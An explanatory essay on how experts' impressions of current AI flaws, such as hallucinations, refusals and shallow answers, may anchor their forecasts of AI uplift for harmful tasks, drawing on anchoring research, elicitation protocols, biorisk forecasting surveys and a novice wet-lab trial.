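# How the flaws of current AI models shape expert forecasts of future uplift

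## What experts are asked about AI uplift, and what anchoring means

AI uplift is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a task, or how much sooner they succeed, with an AI system than with the other tools they would have had. Researchers measure it for ordinary work such as programming and legal research, but governments and AI developers worry most about uplift on harmful tasks, such as breaking into computer networks or misusing biology. The systems involved are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Nobody can run an experiment on a model that does not exist yet, so people planning for future models often use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, and the reasons for them, from specialists.

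Many of those specialists have used AI models that hallucinated, refused requests or gave shallow answers. A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. A refusal happens when a model's safeguards stop it from answering, so it doesn't show whether the model has the knowledge. A shallow answer is correct but too general to act on. Experts have to decide how much weight to give these flaws when they forecast what the models that replace these will do. They risk anchoring, which means staying too close to a starting value or first impression when making a later estimate. But current models are often a sensible starting point, so anchoring has to mean more than being influenced by what the expert has seen.

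### Uplift as a number

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed at a task using a search engine and textbooks, and 15 of 100 similar people succeed when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 5 percentage points (15% minus 10%), or a factor of 1.5 (15% divided by 10%). Both figures are correct, but they aren't interchangeable. A rise from 1% to 6% is also 5 points but multiplies the chance of success by 6, while a rise from 60% to 65% multiplies it by only about 1.08. The phrase "a 50% uplift" is even less clear, because one reader could take it to mean a rise from 10% to 15% and another a rise from 10% to 60%.

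Estimates of uplift also depend on the 10% baseline. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Nearly all of these studies were randomised controlled trials, which assign people by chance to groups with and without AI and compare the results. Some control groups had only basic internet search, while others could consult human experts or use other software. Two experts who agree about a model can therefore give different uplifts if one compares it with using a library and the other with using last year's chatbot. Paskov and colleagues also call "uplift" a misnomer, since not every study finds that access to AI improves performance.

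### Capability, uplift and overall risk

The question "Will AI make this attack easier?" combines three judgments. Capability is what a model can answer or do on its own, measured for instance by the share of exam questions it gets right. Uplift is how much those answers help a particular kind of person with a particular task. Overall risk is how much harm to expect, which also depends on how many people try, how often they try and how much damage a successful attack does.

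In the invented case, the model might score 90% on a written test of the relevant knowledge and still raise the success rate only from 10% to 15%, because people ask it the wrong questions or miss its mistakes. Overall risk need not rise by the same factor of 1.5. If four groups make one attempt each per year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If two more groups also try because the model is available, six attempts at 15% give 0.9 expected successes, more than double the original 0.4, even though the uplift is unchanged.

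*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimates from a similar breakdown: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Murray and colleagues object that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, and not for the risk itself.

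Surveys differ in which of these judgments they ask experts to state. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, first without and then with assumptions about AI capabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that the median expert estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, or fivefold, if models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question asked only for the overall risk, so each expert had to judge, without stating it, how much uplift those capabilities would provide.

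In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) predicted the result of a trial in which novices did laboratory work with or without language models. They also stated how their forecasts of biological risk would change with different results. Readers can therefore tell whether an expert who expects little extra risk doubts that models help people or doubts that the help matters much.

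Separating the three judgments is useful because a flaw can matter more to one than to another. One false statement in fifty barely lowers a model's test score, but it can ruin the attempt of a novice who cannot tell which statement is false. A specialist would probably catch it. A refusal lowers the uplift from a product as its developer supplies it, but is a poor guide to the model's capability.

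### Why anyone asks experts

A good trial is better evidence about the model it tested than anyone's opinion, but the decision usually concerns a different model. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate two questions: how well users do with AI now, and how well they would do a few years after a launch, once they had become much better at using it. A trial measures how well they do now. Another interviewee pointed out that anyone can rerun a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, on the next model, but repeating a trial requires recruiting new participants. Trials also cover only the routes to harm that their designers picked, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others.

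Murray and colleagues similarly considered uplift studies comprehensive but expensive, specific to one model and soon obsolete. They use benchmark scores as evidence of capability and rely on experts to judge what a given score would mean for the chance of a real attack. Regulation adds to the demand for such estimates. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to estimate systemic risks by "state of the art" methods but does not define those methods.

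Suitable experts are scarce. Murray and colleagues wanted people who knew both AI and the risk domain, and needed up to a month of part-time work from them for a single risk model. They suspect that fewer people know both AI and biology than know both AI and cybersecurity. A specialist in the harmful task who does not follow AI research probably gets much of their picture of the models from using them.

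### The IDEA protocol

One established way to collect such judgments is the IDEA protocol, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues) compares it with four other protocols for healthcare decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps for conservation science, and Murray and colleagues apply them to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

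1. **Investigate.** The experts clarify what the question means, and each then gives a private estimate. For a quantity, the expert states the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident he or she is that the truth lies between the two bounds. For the probability of a single event, the expert leaves out the confidence figure.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates under code names, and a facilitator gets them to question the evidence and to sort out different readings of the question. Consensus is not the aim.
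3. **Estimate.** Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by taking the plain average.

Hemming and colleagues give an example in which experts estimated the density of a starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the estimates were 0.50 or below, but the remaining one was high enough to bring the average to 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their estimates and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

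Experts bring their personal experience of AI models to their first private estimate. Hemming and colleagues recommend that organisers hold back background information until the discussion, because experts may anchor on it, even on irrelevant numbers in it. Until then, experts should use their own reasoning and sources. This advice is reasonable for questions about starfish, but for AI uplift it removes only one possible anchor, because an expert's own sources include their recent experience with chatbots.

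Discussion can correct this if someone in the group has seen a stronger model or can explain why an answer was poor. But the starfish experts had one outlier whom the rest of the group disagreed with. If everyone has used the same few models and met the same refusals, no estimate stands out, and the facilitator has no disagreement to explore.

### Anchoring, availability and reasonable extrapolation

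*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the standard account of anchoring. People often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it, and they typically adjust too little, so different starting points produce different answers. In the best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

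Another of their experiments resembles an expert's experience of a model more closely than the wheel does, because the participants produced their own anchors. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The students presumably multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated. The median estimate was 2,250 for the falling sequence and 512 for the rising one, while the correct answer is 40,320.

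The experiment most like an AI forecast is one that Tversky and Kahneman attribute to representativeness, or judging by resemblance, rather than to anchoring. Participants read descriptions of a student teacher's performance in one practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted the teacher's standing five years later. The two sets of judgments were identical. In practice the mistake is much the same as anchoring, because the forecast doesn't move from the present impression.

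Tversky and Kahneman report that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases when they think intuitively. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, lists anchoring, framing effects and selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys, but this doesn't show how much anchoring affects the results.

Anchoring can also make a forecast too high. People overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and Tversky and Kahneman explain this by anchoring on the chance of a single event. For example, seven draws in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, all succeed only 48% of the time. An expert impressed by a model's help with one stage of a long task could overestimate uplift for the same reason.

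Availability is a separate bias in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman mention the driver who thinks accidents are more likely after seeing an overturned car. Similarly, an expert who remembers one spectacular hallucination may believe that a current model errs in 20% of its answers when the true rate is 5%. With anchoring, the expert may know the rate is 5% but adjust too little from it when forecasting the next model's rate. The two errors can add up.

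Reasonable extrapolation also starts from the present model, so it can look just like anchoring. An expert should give a lot of weight to a flaw that has survived several model generations and for which nobody has a promising remedy. As a working test, an estimate is anchored if it gives an observed flaw more weight than the flaw's chance of persisting warrants.

A little arithmetic makes the test usable. Let *q* be the chance that the flaw persists in the future model, *a* the success rate with AI if it does, and *b* the success rate if it does not. The estimate should then be

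*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

In the invented task, 10% succeed without AI. Suppose that 11% would succeed with a future model that still had the flaw, that 19% would succeed with one that did not, and that the flaw has an even chance of persisting. The forecast should then be 15%. An expert who says 12% is treating the flaw as 87.5% likely to persist. If the same expert puts that likelihood at 50%, the two answers conflict, and anchoring is a plausible explanation. But 12% is a coherent forecast if the expert has grounds for 87.5%, and any disagreement should then be about how likely the flaw is to persist.

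The test needs that extra information because the estimates alone seldom show whether an expert anchored. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), one participant gave the same figure for a risk factor no matter how hard the tasks the imagined model could solve. The participant may have anchored, concluded that the factor does not depend on AI, or been tired.

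Some flaws are also more likely to persist than others. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse far more often after an update, while the team was still preparing its study. Developers can raise or lower refusal rates that quickly, but whether hallucinations go away depends on progress in research. The right value of *q* cannot be determined from one later model. If a flaw had an even chance of persisting, an expert who gave it even odds was correct even if the flaw then vanished.

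## How a flaw seen in use becomes a forecast about a later model

An expert who gets a false answer from a chatbot learns about one answer, but a forecast of uplift in 2028 concerns other tasks, other users and another model. To make the forecast, the expert has to judge how able the present model is, given the mistake, and then how much of that judgment will still hold for its successors. People can go wrong at either step, and one error can raise the forecast while the other lowers it. Most of the experiments concern the first step, and most of the participants were members of the public. The second step depends heavily on which flaw the expert saw.

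### From one mistake to the model's general ability

People are used to judging one another from small samples. A colleague who can't work out a percentage probably can't check a statistical analysis either, but someone who fails a problem that nearly everyone gets wrong may still be very good. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI the same way, a habit they call human projection.

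They start from what they call the ability model. Each person or system has a single level of ability in a subject, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. More ability never lowers the chance of success, and more difficulty never raises it. A success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Test designers make similar assumptions when they score school exams. One standard formula that satisfies them is

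chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

so that an agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose an expert thinks a new model's ability is equally likely to be 0 or 3, and watches it attempt an easy task of difficulty −2. A model of ability 0 would fail that task 11.92% of the time, and a model of ability 3 only 0.67% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that its ability is 3 drops from 50% to 0.67 / (0.67 + 11.92), or about 5%. On a hard task of difficulty 3, the failure rates would be 95% and 50%, so a failure would lower that probability only to about 34%. The last column of the table gives the expert's resulting forecast for another hard task.

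| What the expert has seen | Chance of high ability | Chance of success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 27% |
| Failure on an easy task | 5% | 7% |
| Failure on a hard task | 34% | 20% |
| Success on an easy task | 53% | 29% |
| Success on a hard task | 91% | 46% |

This reasoning is sound for a human candidate, but it is sound for an AI model only if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model. Suppose instead that a strong model fails 10% of tasks and a weak one 40%, regardless of how hard people find them. A single failure then lowers the chance that the model is strong from 50% to 20%, whether the task was easy or hard for people, so the failure shouldn't count for more just because a child could have done the task.

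Later correct answers raise the expert's estimate only slowly. If the model fails one simple question and gets nine others right, an expert who applies the human-ability model, with the numbers above, should still give it only a 14% chance of high ability. If instead strong models failed 10% of all tasks and weak models failed 40%, the same record would make the model 91% likely to be strong. These rates are invented, but they show how one wrong answer to a simple question can outweigh nine right ones for an expert who calculates correctly but treats the model as a person.

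Projection can also be partial. In Dreyfuss and Raux's formula, how difficult people think a task is for AI equals λ × its difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × its actual difficulty for AI, where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection).

### What happened when people predicted ChatGPT's answers

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict AI performance. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and defined each question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They then put each question once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it failed around a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including some that almost every adult got right.

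Dreyfuss and Raux paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person, with a bonus for accuracy. The predictions about ChatGPT were very good on average, giving it an 80% chance of being right. But they ranged from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest, when the true figure hardly varied. Predictions about humans fell twice as steeply with difficulty, so either people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or their higher opinion of it masked the projection. Dreyfuss and Raux think the higher opinion is at least part of the explanation. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, predictions followed nearly the same pattern as those about ChatGPT. People seem to have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

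Participants' beliefs about humans explained 39% of the variation in human performance, while their beliefs about ChatGPT explained 0.2% of the variation in its performance. This gap overstates how badly they judged ChatGPT, because someone who knew that it was right 82% of the time at every level of difficulty would have answered "82%" to each question and explained none of the variation. Participants went wrong in believing that they could tell which questions ChatGPT would fail.

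For uplift forecasts, the more worrying error is underrating a model on tasks that are hard for people. Governments ask about these tasks because AI might make them easier. An expert who assumes that they are also hard for the model will tend to underrate it on them, even without having seen it fail.

Dreyfuss and Raux also measured how people revised a belief after one new observation. About 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering a hard question correctly, saw it pass or fail a different question, and estimated again. As the ability model predicts, a failure lowered the estimate more if the question was easy, and a success raised it more if the question was hard. Their regression results imply that a success on a hard question raised the estimate by about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one, but a failure on an easy question lowered it by only about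 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. So a silly mistake does carry extra weight, but an impressive success distorts the forecast more. An expert who has just watched a model solve a specialist problem is at least as much at risk of making a distorted forecast as one who has watched it miscount the letters in a word.

These were lay people answering online questions about school mathematics, and most of them saw a single revealing answer. A virologist or penetration tester who has used models for a year has seen hundreds. Another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments gives some reason to doubt that such experience cures the habit. They had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a human or to an AI system, with feedback each time. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones, and the AI system on 66% of both, so the best policy was to use AI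 only for the hard tasks. One group saw the system presented much like a commercial chatbot, with a name, answers typed out as a person would type them, and instructions that described it as an active agent. In this group, 34% chose to hand everything to the AI system, and only 55% found the best policy. In the other group, which saw a neutral "black box", the figures were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but 60 rounds of practice clearly did not remove the error.

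Professional training doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI output either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions but diagnosed no more accurately, because they gave the predictions the wrong weight.

### Which mistakes people count most heavily

Difficulty is only one feature that people use. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether it also matters how reasonable a wrong answer looks, using a real product, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They picked pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one much odder than the other. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, one bad answer might explain where to install the seat, while a much odder one might recommend a brand of baby food.

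About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable errors, and about 450 saw the odd ones. Belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more among those who saw the odd errors. At the end, 39% of them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the reasonable errors. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful, and the odd errors did not mean it was worse overall.

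Absurd hallucinations are the easiest to catch. A user who asks about car seats and reads about baby food will ask again. A plausible false statement is harder to notice, and a novice may build the rest of the attempt on it. The mistakes that most lower an expert's opinion of a model may therefore have among the smallest effects on its uplift. An expert who collects examples of ridiculous output isn't measuring how often the model would mislead a person who relied on it.

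People also differ in how far they carry a lesson from one topic to another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or left it alone. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate. People thought that physics had some bearing on mathematics but that a television sitcom had none on arithmetic. A statistical model trained on the responses predicted that people would change their estimates in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Mistakes are thus more likely to make people reconsider, though these figures don't measure how far their estimates moved.

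This selectiveness probably offers little protection in an uplift survey, because specialists tend to test a model on their own subject. The forecast covers the same subject, so a failure there seems directly relevant.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) points to a broader kind of generalisation, in which participants expected an AI system's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. The study had 203 people answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimate the scores of either another person or an AI system. Those who received no feedback expected the AI system to outscore them by an average of 3 points out of 12, and another person to outscore them by 0.8. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions and slowly after that. At the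 end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above similarly accurate people.

It isn't obvious how to reconcile this uniform view of AI ability with the uneven inferences that Vafa and colleagues recorded. The methods differed, with participants asked for scores on whole sets of questions in one experiment and for the effect of a single answer in the other. Both experiments also took place while the public was still getting to know chatbots; Kelly and colleagues collected their data in January 2023. But people start with high expectations of AI, which can fall a long way after a mistake, and neither experiment supports the idea that they start out hostile.

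Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called that kind of fall algorithm aversion. They found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative. Other researchers have found that people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux think that projection could help explain the conflict, since it makes people too pessimistic after some observations and too optimistic after others. If they are right, the direction of the bias depends on what each expert happened to see, so an organiser could not correct a panel's forecasts by adding a few points to every estimate.

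### What each flaw is evidence of

So far, "failure" has meant a wrong answer. Experts also complain about refusals and shallow answers, which need separate treatment because they have different causes.

An evasive reply from a human colleague often means ignorance, so people who apply the ability model to an AI may mistake its refusal for a gap in its knowledge. Forecasting whether refusals will persist requires predicting company policy, the law and people's success in getting round safeguards, and a biologist has no special insight into any of these. An estimate about a safeguards-off model, which developers supply to authorised testers without the usual refusals, should exclude all three.

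Shallow answers are harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and give a general reply because the question was general. The parenting chatbot gave different answers to two wordings of the same question, so one disappointing reply is weak evidence of what a model knows. The version also matters. When Dreyfuss and Raux tested GPT-3.5 in August 2023, paying ChatGPT subscribers could already use the stronger GPT-4, so an expert who knew only the free product would have had an outdated picture of what was available. Asking the best available version a few follow-up questions will usually show which explanation is right. If its answers are still general, they are much stronger evidence that the model's ability is limited.

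A novice may not know which follow-up questions to ask. A shallow answer to a naive question is therefore good evidence about present uplift for novices, even though it is poor evidence about what the model knows. Later models might give novices more uplift by asking them for the missing details, without knowing any more about the subject.

Hallucinations are real errors, and experts are right to count them. ChatGPT answered 18% of the mathematics questions wrong, and those answers were hallucinations by the definition used here. To make a forecast, experts need to know how often such errors occur on tasks like the one they are forecasting, and how that rate has changed from one model generation to the next on the same test. Their own experience gives them at best a rough idea of the rate.

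Hallucination is also better treated as a rate than as a flaw that either persists or disappears. Suppose a task has ten steps, each relying on one statement from the model, and a single undetected false statement ruins the attempt. If 5% of the model's statements are false, and the errors are independent, about 60% of attempts will be free of them. At 1%, the figure is about 90%. The model hallucinates in both cases, so an expert who predicts only that future models will still hallucinate has not said anything useful about uplift. The user's skill has a similar effect, since someone who catches four out of five false statements would raise the figure for the worse model from 60% to 90%.

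### From the present model to its successors

In the worked example, the expert who saw an easy task fail put the chance of success on a hard task at 7%, and the expert who saw a hard task fail put it at 20%. If the next model's ability is 3 points higher, their forecasts for that model should be 52% and 66%. Misreading the failure therefore changes the forecast by 14 percentage points, while leaving out the improvement changes it by about 45. The size of the improvement is an assumption, and if it were smaller, leaving it out would matter less relative to misreading the failure. But even experts who interpret today's mistakes carefully need an estimate of how fast models are improving, and many domain experts have no particular basis for one.

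Dreyfuss and Raux left out mathematics questions with pictures or charts because ChatGPT could not yet process images when they collected their data. Updates soon added that ability. Someone who concluded in August 2023 that chatbots couldn't help with anything involving a diagram would have been right about the product at the time but wrong about later versions.

The more general pattern, that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for models and vice versa, may last longer. Dreyfuss and Raux concede that their performance data came from an older model, but maintain that later systems still show this pattern. An expert could reasonably predict that the models of 2028 will make mistakes no competent human would make, without being able to predict which. That would be a prediction about how unpredictable the models will be, and it doesn't imply that they'll be of little help on a given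 task.

They also used a theoretical model to study how projection affects a firm as a technology improves. A firm that projects human difficulty onto AI adopts it later than a firm that judges AI correctly, because early failures on easy tasks make the technology look worse than it is. After adopting AI, the firm uses it too widely, including for tasks that humans do better. Nobody has tested whether expert forecasts follow the same pattern. If they do, a panel could move from underestimating uplift to overestimating it within a few model generations, and its average over the whole period might look deceptively accurate.

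### When a flaw should lower the forecast

Experts have good reason to consider the flaws they have seen, because errors reduce the help that people get and can turn it into harm. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made professional management consultants do worse on a task beyond the model's abilities. The uplift on that task was negative even though the consultants were educated and had every reason to do well. An expert who expects a novice to be misled in the same way therefore has evidence for that view.

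Better models don't automatically solve this, because people trust them more. Vafa and colleagues compared eight language models by how well each one's actual performance matched what people would expect after seeing one answer. When trusting a wrong answer and failing to trust a right one were penalized equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the penalty for trusting a wrong answer was raised to suit a user who needs to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. The differences in the strict setting are slight, and Vafa and colleagues used their statistical model in place of live participants. The direction still makes sense, because someone who has seen a strong model get a difficult question right stops checking, so the few remaining errors do more damage.

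An expert who forecasts modest uplift because of hallucinations might therefore be right to argue that future models will make fewer errors, but that users will also check less and tasks that one mistake can ruin will remain difficult. To assess this argument, one would want to know how quickly the error rate is falling, whether the user gets a warning when something has gone wrong, and whether a failed attempt can be repaired easily. How much a hallucination matters depends on the task at least as much as on the model. A programmer finds out within seconds that code doesn't run, but a person whose mistake shows up only weeks later, or never, gets much less benefit from the same model.

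This argument differs from anchoring because each part of it can change the estimate. If a later model's error rate fell by four-fifths and the expert kept the same figure, the expert would need another reason for it, such as users' growing trust. An expert who can only point to the original bad answer has probably not taken the second step.

### Signs that experts reason from the flaws they have seen

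There is little direct evidence about specialists. Between late April and mid-July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 people from several fields of national security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the institute reported that many of them "see hallucination as intrinsic to AI models", which made systems very hard to rely on without detailed human checking. One respondent said AI could improve a good analysis and make a bad one worse.

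Calling a flaw "intrinsic" seems to imply that later models will share it. If respondents concluded this from their own bad experiences, they were forecasting later models from the flaws of current ones. But they may equally have had technical reasons, such as the way language models generate text from learned patterns. They may also have meant only that the rate will never reach zero, even if it falls a long way. It is also unclear how common the view was, because "many" isn't a percentage.

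The respondents' other answers suggest that they didn't dismiss AI because it makes things up. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than eight in ten thought AI would very likely improve every cyber defence capability they were asked about. In the near term, 57% thought it was helping attackers more than defenders, and they ranked its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities as the biggest cybersecurity risk by a wide margin. Some respondents may have believed both that models invent facts and that they give attackers substantial help. These beliefs are compatible because the same error rate may rule out one use and barely hinder another. An official who acts on one false intelligence report can do serious damage, while an attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again.

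The survey therefore documents a belief about a flaw, but doesn't show whether that belief lowers anyone's forecast of uplift. To find out, researchers would need each expert's estimates of both uplift and future error rates, and would have to check whether the two are consistent.

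## What happened when expert forecasts met results

In two Forecasting Research Institute surveys on AI and biology, experts underestimated AI in one and overestimated it in the other. In the first, respondents thought language models would need more than five years to match top virologists on a written test, but a model did so within months. In the second, respondents thought AI would help novices in a laboratory far more than it did.

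### A test result that came years early

The institute ran the first survey between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and published it in July 2025. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that 59% of the 46 experts had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and another 17% in laboratory biology alone. The other 22 respondents were superforecasters.

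Respondents considered thirteen scenarios for what AI might become able to do. The best known involves the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 questions about troubleshooting failed experiments. About three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and averaged 22%. The survey used a higher threshold, the score of the best of five teams of virologists.

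The median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under this scenario, which the median respondent didn't expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had met the condition by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. TIME reports that the respondents didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, was already testing models on those questions. A second capability on the list, strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats, had probably arrived too.

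The short gap between the survey and the result suggests that respondents misjudged existing models more than the pace of improvement. Unless o3 was a sudden leap, the models available during the survey cannot have been five years away from the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute draws the same conclusion under the heading "Experts are underestimating current LLM capabilities".

The error also fits the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux found. A test on which leading specialists score 22% is extremely hard for humans, so anyone who assumed it would be as hard for a language model would have expected success to be far off.

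Bad experiences with chatbots may also have led the experts to expect a long wait, but this can't be checked from the institute's summary of the study, which doesn't include their reasons or list the models they had used. A flaw that only a specialist would notice can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters also expected a long wait. They were generalists, so they are less likely to have caught chatbots making mistakes in virology.

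Respondents may also have misjudged the virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the researchers measured the human teams against the models only after seeing the forecasts, so respondents had to guess how well a top team would do. Someone who guessed 90% would reasonably have forecast a later date than someone who guessed 50%. Forecasts that seem to underestimate AI may therefore partly reflect high expectations of the experts.

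### What the fivefold increase meant

After o3 passed the threshold, TIME's headline was that today's AI "could make pandemics 5 times more likely". The conclusion that the risk had already risen to 1.5% depends on the experts standing by their estimate after learning that its condition had been met, and there is a good reason they might not.

The experts had to suppose that AI reached the threshold in the first quarter of 2026. To someone who expected this in the 2030s, such an early success would mean that AI in general was progressing much faster than expected, and that models could probably do many other worrying things. The 1.5% may include the risk from all of those. But if the test was easier for models than it looked, passing it is much weaker evidence of general progress or other worrying abilities.

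The institute's second survey, which it ran after Active Site approached it in August 2025, gives some support to this reading. When its 77 respondents estimated the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, o3's result was already public. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before it assumed any new capability. The estimates matched even though the second survey used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage but fewer than 100,000 deaths. These were different panels, and some respondents may not have heard about the test result. Still, a comparable group put the risk far below 1.5%. The institute told TIME that it planned to ask the original experts again, which would be a better check.

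The first panel also estimated how much safeguards would help. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a live virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With measures against jailbreaking (getting round a model's refusals) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median estimate fell to 0.4%. So experts thought the danger from a capable model depended partly on safeguards, but the estimates don't show how much difference they thought refusals alone would make, because the question combined the two measures.

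### The laboratory trial and the forecasts of it

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, tested uplift directly in a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks related to producing a virus, three of which counted as the core sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

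The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block such requests, so refusals probably explain little of the results. They also included o3, which had matched the virologists on the test. The trial therefore came close to testing how much a model with that score would help a person with no training, which experts in the first survey had to imagine.

Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its second panel what share of each group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the outcome, with the difference and the ratio calculated from them.

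| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Both expert groups together | 20% | 40% | +20 points | 2.0 |
| Virologists alone | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.33 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The median forecast implied that about 21 of the 77 novices with AI would finish. Four did, compared with five of the 76 without AI.

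Superforecasters came closest to both figures and virologists were furthest away, but the groups were small. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the differences between them are noisy, and none of its four comparisons between groups was statistically significant. It also redrew the samples at random many times, and in more than 75% of the redraws superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. This is decent support for the order, but not enough to justify choosing a panel based on it.

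The ranking also depends on whether forecasters are judged on success rates or on uplift. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.33, less than the other groups expected. Applying that factor to the true internet-only rate of 6.6% gives a forecast of about 9% for the AI group, while the superforecasters' factor of 2 gives 13%. These ratios come from group medians, so it's possible that no individual virologist expected a factor of 1.33. Still, the virologists' overestimate of novices isn't a good reason to dismiss their forecast of uplift.

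### What the trial can and cannot rule out

Nine of the 153 participants succeeded, too few for the trial to provide much evidence about whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them. The panel's implied factor of 2.25 is within that range.

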